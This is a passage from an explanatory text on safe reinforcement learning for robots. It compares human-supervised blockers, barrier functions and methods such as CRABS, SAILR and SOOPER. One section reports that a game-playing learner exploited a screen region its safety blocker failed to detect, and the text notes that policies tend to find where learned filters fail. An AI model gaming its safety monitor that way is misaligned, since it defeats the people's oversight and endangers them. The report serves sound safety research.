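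Supervision prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple. The learning program caused more than 10,000 in each game without it. The Blocker from Pong also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues used it with other learning programs, including one they had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

In the third game, Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The first version of the Blocker worked well until the program had played about 16 million frames. The program then learned to earn more points by dying and repeating the level. It moved to the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared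 with 0.005 without supervision. A few wrong labels had therefore made the Blocker much less effective, and a policy that gains from a dangerous action will tend to find the cases that a learned filter misses.

### Why does a careful robot need more supervision?

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

C = t · ρ · N.

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic action. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which gives a little over four hours.

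ρ was so low because an untrained program tries catastrophic actions all the time. Once the program had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the person had supervised such a careful program from the beginning, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A robot that starts with a good policy is safer to watch, but it gives the person far fewer mistakes to label. Saunders and colleagues suggest seeking out dangerous situations on purpose, or asking for supervision only when the program reaches an unfamiliar situation.

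Supervising a physical robot is also harder because a person can't slow it down the way Saunders and colleagues slowed down their games. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 12.5 centimetres in the quarter of a second an operator might need to react. In the games, the person could also prevent every catastrophe at the last moment, but a robot that has lost its balance may be impossible to save by the time the danger is obvious. If a person had to catch 120 dangerous actions on a real robot and missed one in twenty, the robot would still take six of them.

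### How much human help do real robots need?

Human intervention has become a common way to speed up learning on real robot arms. In HIL-SERL, one such method, an operator watches the arm during training and takes over to correct it when it gets into difficulty. The program learns from these corrections as well as from the arm's own attempts. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared HIL-SERL with three methods that automate part of the operator's work. They tested the methods on five tasks with one real arm, including inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel.

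One of the automated methods, AutoSERL, guides the arm back to a single successful demonstration. Another, UniIntervene, detects when the expected reward keeps falling and calls a recovery policy learned beforehand. UniIntervene++ learns during training which of three options to use: the learning policy, a correction towards a demonstrated path, or a *CodePolicy*, which combines prepared movements based on the objects' estimated positions. It also regularly runs the learning policy without help to measure its progress.

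| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

These figures are averages over the five tasks, and the success rates are based on 60 test episodes per task. Training with UniIntervene++ took 29 to 131 minutes. The longest run was for a task in which the arm moves a ring. A person controlled 0.3% of the steps in that run, or about 24 seconds. With HIL-SERL, a person controlled 39% of the steps in the same task, which would be about 51 minutes if training also lasted 131 minutes.

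The time at the controls is only part of the human effort. Lin and colleagues kept a person available to take over if UniIntervene++ led the arm into an unsafe state, which happened mainly early in training. This person presumably had to watch the arm for much longer than 24 seconds. The automated helpers also intervened often, and together with people they controlled an average of 56% of the steps. When Lin and colleagues removed the CodePolicy in two tasks, the arm never succeeded in either. The designers had therefore replaced most of the human corrections with knowledge they programmed in advance.

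Lin and colleagues report interventions and successes but not how many violations occurred, which is the main limitation of these results for the bootstrapping problem. About one in ten test episodes still failed with UniIntervene++, but a failure such as a plug missing its socket doesn't necessarily cause damage. A lower intervention rate could also mean that the arm made more mistakes without anybody stopping it, although the higher success rate makes this less likely.

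Takeovers are also difficult to use as danger labels, because operators step in when the robot is making no progress as well as when it is about to break something. RLIF, an earlier method, gives a negative reward at the start of every intervention, which is reasonable if the aim is to do the task well. But a safety critic trained on the same interventions would learn to label slow, harmless movements as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues avoided this by telling the supervisor to block only catastrophic actions, however badly the program played. On a robot, the operator could press a separate button to signal danger.

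### Can one label cover a whole attempt?

Labelling every action takes a lot of time, and it may be hard to tell which one caused a spill. It is easier to watch a whole attempt and label it safe or unsafe. Low and Kumar (2025) present TraCeS, a method that uses these labels to estimate how much each step contributed to the danger.

A neural network gives each step a score between 0 and 1, based on the current state and action and a summary of what has happened so far. The estimated probability that the whole attempt was safe is the product of the scores,

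P(safe) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T.

Training adjusts the scores until the products match the labels. Suppose a robot reaches for a carton, grips it, turns quickly and puts it down, and the milk spills. Reaching, gripping and putting down also occur in safe attempts, where the product must be close to 1, so their scores must be close to 1 too. Only the quick turn can score low. With scores of 1, 0.98, 0.1 and 1, the attempt has a 9.8% probability of being safe. Since no score exceeds 1, a good step after a bad one can't raise that probability.

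The learning program then trains the policy with an adjustable penalty based on the negative logarithm of each step's score. In 12 simulated tasks, an attempt counted as unsafe if it contained more than 25 violating steps, but TraCeS was given neither this limit nor labels showing which steps were violations. Its final policies stayed within the limit on average in all 12 tasks. They still averaged between 17 and 24 violating steps per attempt in four of the tasks, which involved simulated walking and running machines.

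In the eight tasks for which Low and Kumar give label counts in their main comparison, TraCeS needed between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled attempts during online learning, in addition to those used for pre-training. A person who took ten seconds to label each attempt would need about 8 to 16 hours. In the experiments, a script provided the labels and, unlike the human supervisor in Road Runner, made no mistakes of judgement.

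These labels also come too late to prevent damage, because the person gives them after the attempt. The labelled attempts have to include unsafe ones, or every score could stay at 1. Attempts from old recordings or a simulator cause no new damage, but TraCeS also needs fresh ones as the policy changes. Low and Kumar found that the inferred cost was usually highest in the five steps after an attempt exceeded the limit. A safety critic would still have to work backwards from there to learn which earlier actions should trigger a warning.

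## Can a robot start from what is known to be safe?

Most of the methods described so far learn about danger from examples of it, whether staged, simulated or interrupted at the last moment. A robot can instead begin with actions already known to be harmless and try a new one only if its existing knowledge implies that this one is harmless too. In the milk task, the arm might first carry the carton slowly and upright, then speed up a little at a time. If every inference is correct, it never spills anything. The inferences depend on knowledge from before the robot started, so it matters how that knowledge was obtained and whether anything broke in the process.

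### Rules written down in advance

Sometimes the designer can state the danger as a rule, such as that a robot must not touch the wall. The rule defines the forbidden states, but not the actions that lead to them. The wheeled robot from the braking example needs 25 centimetres to stop from 2 metres per second if the floor's friction coefficient is 0.8. If it is 20 centimetres from the wall at that speed, it has not yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid doing so. Luo and Ma call such a state *irrecoverable*.

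*Reachability analysis* finds the irrecoverable states by working backwards. It starts with the set of forbidden states, adds every state in which all available actions might lead to a state already in the set, and repeats this until there are no more to add. This allows for error in the model of the robot's motion. If the designer knows only that the friction is between 0.4 and 0.8, the analysis has to assume 0.4, and it rules out everything within 51 centimetres of the wall at that speed. A better measurement of the friction could let the robot use up to 26 centimetres more of the floor without a collision. The method therefore needs a motion model with a known maximum error, as well as the forbidden states and the grid described earlier.

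A *control barrier function* replaces the grid with a formula. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is negative in every forbidden state, and the robot may take only actions that keep h from falling too fast. A common condition requires h at the next step to be at least α times its present value, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, a robot at h = 0.5 must keep h at or above 0.45 at the next step and 0.405 at the one after, so it can approach the boundary but never cross it. The condition must hold for the worst outcome the model allows. If the model predicts 0.47 with an error of up to 0.03, h could fall to 0.44, which is below the 0.45 limit, so the robot has to choose another action.

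Choosing h is the difficult part. Suppose h is the distance to the wall in metres, and the robot chooses an action every tenth of a second. If it is half a metre from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, it travels another 16 centimetres in the next step even under full braking. h is then 0.34, but the condition requires at least 0.45, so no action is allowed, even though the robot could easily stop in time. If h is instead the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, it starts at about 0.25 and stays there while the robot brakes fully, so braking is allowed. Luo and Ma tried a barrier function they had designed in simulated balancing tasks. The learner earned little reward and committed many violations. Luo and Ma suspect that it sometimes had no action that would keep it inside the permitted region.

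All of this assumes that the robot knows its position and speed. A camera provides neither directly. Three greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels contain 12,288 numbers, and a change in the lighting can alter all of them while the distance to the wall stays the same. To apply the rule, a program has to estimate the distance from the images, and the designer also needs a limit on the error. If the estimate can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the robot must keep 5 centimetres further away. Nobody may know such a limit when the estimate comes from a neural network that sees an unfamiliar object. Predicting future images instead would require a model of thousands of changing quantities. Luo and Ma found it harder to learn an accurate model with realistic error margins as the number of state dimensions grew.

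### When part of the rule is missing

A designer may know the form of a rule but not its numbers. Suppose milk spills when θ + k·a exceeds b, where θ is the carton's tilt in degrees and a is its acceleration in metres per second squared. The designer does not know b, and knows only that k is not negative. The records contain one spill, at 22 degrees with no acceleration, so b is below 22. They also contain a safe attempt at 14 degrees with an acceleration of 2, so 14 + 2k is at most b. Therefore, k is below 4.

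The robot can now infer that 10 degrees with an acceleration of 3 is safe, although nobody has tried it. Since k is below 4, 10 + 3k is less than 14 + 2k, which is at most b. At 12 degrees with the same acceleration, the answer is uncertain, because k = 3 and b = 20 fit the records but would mean a spill. The first inference depends on the recorded spill, because without it k could be 5 and b could be 24, and those values would mean a spill at 10 degrees too.

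A robot that knows the form of the rule therefore learns far more from a single violation than a safety critic, which has to learn the form as well. But if the form is wrong, for example because the milk also sloshes at certain rhythms, the robot will treat false conclusions as certain.

Suppose a robot learns its policy and the missing numbers together. If the records already imply that an attempt is safe, the robot learns nothing about k or b from seeing no spill. As with the plastic cups, it can narrow the range without risk only by measuring how close it came to a spill.

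When the cost function is unknown, Wendl and colleagues' learner estimates the cost from numerical measurements in its experience and adds a margin for uncertainty. If the predicted cost is 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.1 and the margin is twice the uncertainty, the learner treats the cost as 0.4. The designer has to assume that the cost changes smoothly from one state to the next.

### How far does one safe measurement reach?

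The rover's inference about the slope ahead can be stated generally. If a safety margin is m at one point and changes by at most L per unit of distance, it can't fall below zero anywhere within a distance m/L of that point.

Suppose a sensor measures the smallest gap between the milk and the rim of an open carton while the arm carries it. At 0.2 metres per second the gap is 12 millimetres, and the designer knows that it shrinks by at most 40 millimetres for every extra metre per second. The arm can then safely go 12/40 = 0.3 metres per second faster. If it tries the highest certified speed each time, and the milk actually spills above 0.8 metres per second, the attempts might go like this:

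| Speed tried (m/s) | Gap measured (mm) | Certified up to (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.65 |
| 0.65 | 3 | 0.725 |
| 0.725 | 1.5 | 0.7625 |

The arm halves its distance from the limit with each attempt and never crosses it. If the sensor can be wrong by 2 millimetres, the arm has to subtract that much from every measurement. After the first attempt, it can then treat only speeds up to 0.45 metres per second as safe, and its later attempts get no faster than about 0.7.

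The weak point of this method is that the designer has to assume a value for L. In this example the gap shrinks by 20 millimetres for each extra metre per second of speed, so assuming 40 is cautious. If the designer had assumed 10, the robot would have treated 1.4 metres per second as safe after the first measurement, and the arm would have spilled the milk on its second attempt. The designer can estimate L from graded measurements without any spills, but these measurements do not rule out a sudden change at a speed nobody has measured.

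Gaussian-process methods replace the fixed L with a margin of error that grows with distance from the measurements. Safe Bayesian optimisation uses this margin to tune a controller, testing only settings whose predicted safety stays above the limit after the margin is subtracted. Wendl and colleagues trace the technique to a 2015 method by Sui and colleagues and note its successes on real systems. It starts from points that somebody has already declared safe, as does *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, which followed a year later.

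These methods work best with few quantities, because each added quantity multiplies the number of measurements needed, as it did the number of grid points for the seven-joint arm. Safe Bayesian optimisation avoids some of this growth by considering only the controller's settings. But a neural-network policy has many thousands of settings, and Wendl and colleagues say that safe Bayesian optimisation can handle only a few.

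### CRABS: learning where the safe region ends

Luo and Ma's method, CRABS, starts with a policy that is safe but earns almost nothing, then gradually enlarges the region in which the robot may explore. It uses a *barrier certificate*, a function h that certifies a particular policy. The certificate has to meet three conditions:

- h is at least zero at the starting state.
- h is negative in every forbidden state.
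- From any state where h is at least zero, the policy always moves to another such state.

A robot that follows the policy then stays in the region where h is at least zero, which contains no forbidden state. The designer must specify the forbidden states exactly, but doesn't have to know which of the remaining states are irrecoverable, because the method finds those through the third condition.

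Luo and Ma build the first two conditions into the formula for h:

h(s) = 1 − log(1 + exp(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s).

Here f is a neural network and s₀ is the starting state. B is a handwritten function that is about 0 in allowed states and above 1 in forbidden ones. At the starting state the logarithm is about 0.69, so h is about 0.31 whatever the network's output. In a forbidden state, B alone makes h negative.

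Only the third condition requires training. The program keeps 10,000 candidate states inside the region and moves them towards places where the policy might lead out of it. It then adjusts the network to remove the failures it has found. It also penalizes a new region for leaving out parts of the old one.

During exploration, the program generates 100 noisy variants of the policy's action and picks one that it predicts will keep the robot inside the region. If no variant qualifies, the robot follows the certified policy. The new data improve the motion model, so the program can certify a larger region and repeat the process.

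Five neural networks trained on the same data make the predictions, and the program requires all five to predict that an action is safe. If all five wrongly predict that an action is safe, this check will not catch the error. Luo and Ma describe the networks as a practical approximation and do not claim a formal guarantee for the complete system.

They tested CRABS on four simulated tasks in which the best policy has to avoid a limit, and in three of them it has to stay close to it:

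| Task | Rewarded behaviour | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | Keep a pole vertical | Tilt of 1.5 radians (86 degrees) |
| Tilt | Hold the pole at a steep angle | Tilt of 1.5 radians |
| Move | Move a cart far from the centre while balancing a pole | Tilt of 0.2 radians (11 degrees), cart position of 0.9 |
| Swing | Swing the pole on the cart as widely as possible | Tilt of 1.5 radians, cart position of 0.9 |

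CRABS committed no violations in any of its four runs per task. The other methods, including SQRL and Recovery RL, had up to several hundred unsafe attempts. SQRL and Recovery RL had also received 40,000 recorded steps of safe and unsafe behaviour, and Luo and Ma did not count the violations in those steps. But a standard learner earned more reward than CRABS in Move and Swing. One run of Swing took about 60 hours of computing, 33 of them for the barrier certificate.

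The count of zero violations starts only once the safe policy is available. To get this policy, Luo and Ma ran the standard learner for 100,000 steps, checked its policy every 10,000 steps and kept the first one that was safe. That learner almost certainly dropped the pole many times. For these tasks, an engineer could have written a balancing controller by hand, so the violations were probably avoidable. For a task with no such controller, finding the first safe policy could be the harder part of the problem.

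### ActSafe: extending a set of safe policies

CRABS enlarges a region of states. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, apply the smoothness argument to whole policies. Their learner starts with at least one policy whose expected cost per episode is within the budget. It can add another policy if

(highest plausible cost of the known policy) + (distance between the two policies) ≤ budget.

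The highest plausible cost of a policy comes from a motion model with a margin of error. The distance between two policies is an upper limit on how much the expected cost could change because the second policy acts differently. If the budget is 10 and a known policy has a highest plausible cost of 7, the learner may add any policy within a distance of 3 of that policy.

This distance grows very quickly. Let Δ be the difference between the two policies' actions at each step. For small differences over T steps, the distance is

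T · (L_c + T · C · L_f / σ) · Δ,

where L_c and L_f limit how fast the cost and the motion change with the action, C is the largest cost per step, and σ is the size of the random disturbances. For an episode of 100 steps, with L_c, L_f and C all equal to 1 and σ = 0.1, the distance is about 100,000 times Δ. A distance of 3 then allows the actions to differ by only 0.00003, on a scale where full steering runs from −1 to 1. As and colleagues acknowledge that this way of extending the set is difficult to carry out in continuous spaces.

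Their practical version therefore drops the distance. It tests each policy on all the motion models that fit the data and accepts it only if the highest predicted cost is within the budget. At first the learner chooses the accepted policy whose results it can predict least well, because it will learn the most from trying it. Once its model has improved enough, it starts pursuing the reward. As and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with high probability, and that the learner eventually comes close to the best policy it can reach by extending the initial set.

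In two simulated balancing tasks, the learner used a Gaussian-process model and violated no safety constraints in ten exploratory episodes. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty earned more reward in the end but was unsafe.

The tasks with camera images, also simulated, needed a different start. As and colleagues consider it impractical to guarantee safety with an untrained neural network, so they let every method collect data for 200,000 steps without penalizing unsafe behaviour. After that, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the earlier methods. A real arm that chooses five actions per second would need about 11 hours for this phase. As and colleagues compare the phase to supervised work in a controlled setting and suggest simulators and recorded demonstrations as other sources of a first safe policy.

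### SAILR: handing over to a safe policy

A robot can also try policies that nobody has certified as safe if a safe policy can take over at any time. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) use such a backup policy in SAILR, the method they present in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. They assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe and that the backup policy is safe when run from the starting state, but it can be bad at the task.

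Before each action, the program compares the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy with the risk of following the backup policy immediately. If the first risk is higher by more than a threshold η, the program switches to the backup policy.

Recovery RL and SQRL intervene based only on an action's absolute risk. Suppose every action available to the robot, including the backup's, carries a 50% risk. A method with an absolute threshold of 10% would always intervene, although intervening does not help. SAILR would leave the learner in control because the learner's action is no riskier than the backup's.

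When the backup policy takes over, it keeps controlling the real robot, but the learner's record of the attempt ends with a penalty of −1, as if the robot had failed. This lets the designer use an ordinary learning algorithm. If the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy under these conditions, that policy is nearly as safe as the backup and can run without it, unlike the task policy in Recovery RL, which can't run alone.

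Wagener and colleagues prove that, if the risk estimates are correct, the protected robot's discounted probability of failure during training is at most the backup's plus η/(1 − γ), where η is the threshold and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the limit, so a backup that fails in 2% of cases gives an upper limit of 12%. At a threshold of 0.01, the limit exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative.

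An error of 0.001 in the risk estimates adds almost another 0.2 to the limit. The designer therefore needs very accurate estimates of the risk of actions that the backup policy would never take. Wagener and colleagues suggest getting these estimates from recorded data or by planning ahead with a model. Recorded data may bring back the original problem, since the records have to show where those actions lead. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR still made unsafe attempts, but only a small fraction as many as standard methods.

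### How SOOPER decides when to hand over

Wendl and colleagues' method is called SOOPER. It starts with a *prior policy* that keeps the expected cost of an episode within a budget d. It also learns a motion model that gives an uncertainty u for each prediction. From these, it calculates a pessimistic estimate of future cost,

Q(s, a) = E[ (c₀ + λu₀) + γ(c₁ + λu₁) + γ²(c₂ + λu₂) + … ].

The robot first takes action a, then follows the prior policy. At each step, the term λu adds a penalty for uncertainty in the model's predictions. Adding this penalty is simpler than searching all plausible models for the worst one.

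At step t, the learner may carry out its proposed action if

(cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d,

where the cost so far is also discounted. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the discount γᵗ has fallen to 0.8, as it does after about 22 steps with γ = 0.99. A predicted cost of 4 gives 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2, so the learner may act. A predicted cost of 6 gives 10.8, so the prior policy takes over and stays in control until the end of the episode.

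The learner practises mainly inside its own model, where it can safely try dangerous actions. A simulated attempt ends as soon as the rule would hand over control, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn. If that estimate is 20, the learner gains by avoiding the handover only if it can safely earn more than 20 on its own. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. These visits gradually improve the model's predictions, which allows the learner to act on its own for longer.

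When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in two simulated tasks, the learner kept proposing unsafe behaviour because it never learned that the prior policy would have to intervene. With the early endings, the number of interventions fell during training.

### What does SOOPER guarantee?

Wendl and colleagues state that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. Like any limit on an expected total, this still permits some violations. Setting the budget to zero to prevent them would stop the learner from ever acting, because the left side of the rule is never negative. Wendl and colleagues list limits on the probability of entering particular states as future work.

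The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail on a robot |
|---|---|
| Random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution | A wheel may slip for several steps in a row |
| Motion, reward and cost change smoothly, at known maximum rates | A collision changes the motion and the cost abruptly |
| The motion belongs to a known class of functions of limited complexity | Loose cables or worn joints may behave more irregularly |
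| The model's error margin always contains the true motion | Several neural networks may share the same error |
| The prior policy meets the budget under every motion model considered possible at the start, and is never more costly than the best safe policy from any state | The real robot may differ from the simulator by more than the designer allowed for |

The robot's initial safety depends on the last assumption. Suppose a designer assumes a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 0.8 and trains a prior policy that brakes 41 centimetres before the wall, which is just enough distance to stop on the slipperiest of those floors. If the real coefficient is 0.4, the robot hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second. Handing over to the prior policy cannot prevent this, because that policy itself brakes too late for this floor.

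The proof can also require a very large λ. The required value is C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ, where n is the number of state dimensions, β sets the width of the error margin, σ is the size of the disturbances, and C limits both the cost per step and the model's initial uncertainty. With γ = 0.99, n = 4, σ = 0.1 and C = β = 1, λ is 2,970. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 3 to every step, and four such steps would use up a budget of 10. In a simulated balancing task, Wendl and colleagues found that raising λ made the learner keep within the budget more reliably but somewhat reduced its reward.

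The proof follows the episode step by step. At the start, the robot could follow the prior policy and stay within the budget. Each action that passes the test leaves this option open, because its predicted cost includes handing over to the prior policy immediately afterwards. The argument works if the outcome of every action is certain and the model's margin is correct.

When outcomes are random, the argument appears to have a gap. Suppose the budget is 0.1, a collision costs 1 and the prior policy never collides. The learner tries a shortcut with a 5% chance of collision at every step. The first step passes the test because 0.05 is less than 0.1. If the robot doesn't collide, its accumulated cost stays at 0, so each later step passes too. Over ten steps, the probability of a collision is 40%, and the expected cost is about four times the budget, ignoring discounting. The rule counts past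 collisions but leaves out the risk of earlier steps that didn't end in one. The measured costs are therefore better evidence of SOOPER's safety than the theorem.

ActSafe would reject a policy that takes this shortcut, because it predicts the whole policy's risk before the episode begins and would find that it is 40%. With a threshold of 0.001, SAILR would block the first step, because that step's 5% risk exceeds the prior policy's risk of zero by more than the threshold. SAILR's upper limit on risk also allows for a small extra risk at every step.

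| | ActSafe | SAILR | SOOPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program checks | The whole policy, before the episode | Each action, compared with the backup policy | Each action, compared with the remaining budget |
| If the check fails | The program chooses another policy | The backup policy takes over | The prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode |
| Performance guarantee | Covers the policy after exploration | Covers the final policy | Covers the total reward lost during training |

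The last row shows SOOPER's main theoretical advance. Because ActSafe ignores reward while it explores, it may earn very little. For SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total shortfall in reward compared with the best safe policy. If the motion is simple enough to learn, the average shortfall per episode approaches zero.

### How did SOOPER perform?

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER in five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. To imitate the move from a simulator to a real robot, they trained the prior policies under different physics from the test. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five tasks. Its final performance was about as good as, or better than, that of every other method that stayed within the limit. Each cost measurement was normally an average over 128 attempts, so some attempts could have ended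 badly even when the average was within the limit.

The method also kept the average cost within the limit when random noise broke the first assumption by changing the commands by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1.

SOOPER also worked from camera images in a simulated task with a pole on a cart. An image-processing network, trained beforehand under altered physics, reduced three small images to a shorter description. The motion model then predicted this description instead of the pixels. This avoids some of the difficulty of writing rules for images, though only in a simple scene on which the network had already been trained.

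A prior policy can also speed up learning. In one simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find. SOOPER used a policy trained on the larger goal as its prior. A version of SAILR started learning from the same policy, but its backup could only brake. Both stayed safe, but SOOPER learned faster. Two versions that had to learn the task policy from scratch had not succeeded after 200 episodes.

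In the hardware test, the remote-controlled race car received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the commands and position measurements made the car harder to control. Over five training runs that started from a policy trained in simulation, the car ended with about twice that policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

The cost of touching a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so hitting one at 2 metres per second incurred four times the cost of hitting it at 1 metre per second. A gentle touch had a low cost, so the limit could allow it. The cost jumps at the tyre's edge, which breaks the smoothness assumption, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the experiment. A motion-capture system tracked the car, and the designers had written the tyres' positions into the cost function, so the car did not have to discover what to avoid.

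Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policies in simulation, varying the physics and adding a penalty wherever the simulated versions disagreed about the next state. The policies could learn from collisions there without damaging anything. The remaining risk was that the real robot would behave differently from all the simulated versions.

In a second hardware experiment, the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded steps on the real car, roughly ten minutes of data. SOOPER again improved on it and kept within the limit in five runs. However, the car was following the policy from the simulator when these steps were recorded, so collecting the data safely still depended on the simulator.

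## What happens to the risk estimate once the robot avoids danger?

A robot that starts with a good risk estimate or a safe fallback policy soon causes few violations, so it collects hardly any new examples of danger. But its task policy keeps changing, so the risk estimate has to stay accurate for behaviour that the old examples may not include.

### Why do false alarms outlast missed dangers?

Suppose a robot arm estimates the spill risk of each movement as the share of past attempts that ended in a spill, and refuses any movement with an estimate above 5%.

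A brisk lift spills milk in 2% of attempts, which is acceptable, but the first spill happens on the fifth attempt. The estimate jumps to 20%, and the arm stops using the lift. Fifteen more attempts without a spill would bring the estimate down to 5%, but the filter doesn't allow any, so the false alarm is permanent. Any spill in the first 19 attempts would have the same effect, and the chance of at least one is 32%.

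A sharp turn spills milk in 20% of attempts. There is a 33% chance that the first five attempts cause no spill, which leaves the risk estimate at 0. The arm then keeps using the turn until it spills, which takes five more attempts on average. If the spill comes on the tenth attempt, the estimate rises to 10% and the arm stops using the turn, but it has discovered the danger only by committing a violation.

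Over time, the arm therefore corrects its missed dangers, each after at least one spill, but keeps its false alarms. Penalties can have a similar effect on the policy itself. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) warns that heavy penalties for early violations can trap a learner in cautious behaviour and keep it away from risky regions with high rewards.

Unlike updating an entry in this table of separate movements, training a neural network on one action also changes its estimates for similar ones. If the robot is allowed a slightly slower lift and never spills, the estimated risk of the brisk lift may fall too. But the estimate can also fall for a dangerous action that resembles a safe one.

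### How do old violations fade from training?

Suppose a robot starts with 20,000 recorded steps, of which 500 are violations. A training batch of 1,000 randomly chosen steps contains about 25 violations. The robot then adds 100,000 safe steps. The 500 violations are now spread among 120,000 steps, so a batch contains about four. If the program has room for only 100,000 steps and deletes the oldest first, no violations remain.

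A smaller share of violations can lower the risk estimate even for dangerous actions, because the network's output is roughly an average over similar records. Suppose the network gives nearly the same output for passing an obstacle at 2 centimetres, which always led to a collision, and at 4 centimetres, which is safe. With 500 records of each, the output with the smallest squared error is 0.5. After 10,000 more safe passes at 4 centimetres, it is 500/11,000, or about 0.045. A threshold of 0.05 would then allow both distances. With enough training the network might learn to separate them, but this reduces its error less as collisions become rarer in its batches.

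*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) described this problem early on in deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the future reward of each action. When such a network learns to avoid a catastrophe, the catastrophe makes up less and less of its training data, even if the program draws from all past experience. Eventually the network's estimates can change so much that the policy returns to the old mistake. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning *catastrophic forgetting*.

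Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this in a very simple simulated game. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. It earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. To play well, it only has to move left above a certain height and right below it. The standard network learned this quickly, but with continued training it began to move right from every position and fell off again.

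Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, uses a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near. After each catastrophe, the program saves the last few states leading up to it in a danger memory, which it never empties, and the episode's earlier states in a safe memory. Each training batch for the second network draws equally from both memories, however rare catastrophes have become. The program then subtracts the predicted danger, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward that the first network is trained to predict.

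In the hill game, every learner with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In a pole-balancing task, Lipton and colleagues saved the last 20 states because saving only five gave a warning too late for the cart to recover. The method also earned more reward than the standard network in three Atari games, but in one of them, Seaquest, it lost lives about as often. None of the tests involved a robot.

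Lipton and colleagues trained the standard network on old catastrophes more often, but it did no better than before. They concluded that the network also needs to learn about the dangerous states that come before a catastrophe. A safety critic already learns about those states through its recursive target, so extra copies of old violations may help it more.

Repeating danger records to prevent forgetting also distorts the risk estimate. Suppose danger states make up 0.5% of all records but half of every batch. This multiplies the odds of danger by 199. A state with a true risk of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become about 2 to 1, so a network trained on these batches outputs 67%. To avoid the resulting false alarms, the designer can divide the network's output odds by 199 or give each repeated record less weight in the training error.

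Another option is to stop training the risk estimate, as Li and colleagues did with their world model. Freezing the network prevents forgetting but also keeps it from learning about new dangers.

### Why is a low estimate not evidence of safety?

A neural network outputs a number for every input, even for states unlike any in its training data. Suppose an arm has recorded movements at up to 0.5 metres per second, but carried only sealed cartons above 0.3 and so never spilled anything at those speeds. The critic may learn that speed is harmless and estimate the risk of a spill as 0.01 at 0.9 metres per second. If the carton is open, this estimate is a guess, but it looks the same as one based on a thousand attempts.

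In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) discuss filters that use a learned world model to predict danger from camera images. Covering every dangerous situation in the training data is very hard. They warn that the filters may miss new hazards and even fail to prevent familiar ones, because they confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe.

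Improving the task policy tends to make the problem worse, because training favors faster or shorter ways to do the task, and these are often missing from the records. It also selects for errors in the critic, as happened with the Blocker in Road Runner. Suppose a robot considers 100 unfamiliar actions that each carry a 30% risk, and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each action has only a 2.3% chance of getting an estimate below 10%, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of them does. If that action has a high expected reward, the robot will choose it. Real errors are usually similar for similar actions, so the exact figure would differ. Still, a critic that correctly flags 98% of dangerous actions can fail much more often on the ones the policy selects.

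### How does a conservative critic raise the estimate?

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues deliberately make the critic overestimate risk. Their method needs only a signal that a failure has occurred, so they accept a few failures during training and try to keep the number small.

The conservative critic adds a term to the training error of an ordinary safety critic. It minimises

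α · ( E[Q(s, a_rec)] − E[Q(s, a_π)] ) + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a_rec) − y)² ].

Here y is the usual training target, s is a recorded state, a_rec is the action recorded in that state, and a_π is an action the current policy would take there. The first part lowers the estimate for recorded actions and raises it for the policy's actions, and the weight α determines how strongly.

If the program could adjust the estimate for each action separately, the result would be

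Q = y + α · (π/β − 1),

where π is the probability that the current policy takes the action in that state, and β is the action's share of the records for that state. The table shows the effect for α = 0.05 and three invented actions:

| Action | Share of the records | Probability under the current policy | Change in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow turn | 60% | 30% | −0.025 |
| Medium turn | 30% | 30% | 0 |
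| Fast turn | 10% | 40% | +0.15 |

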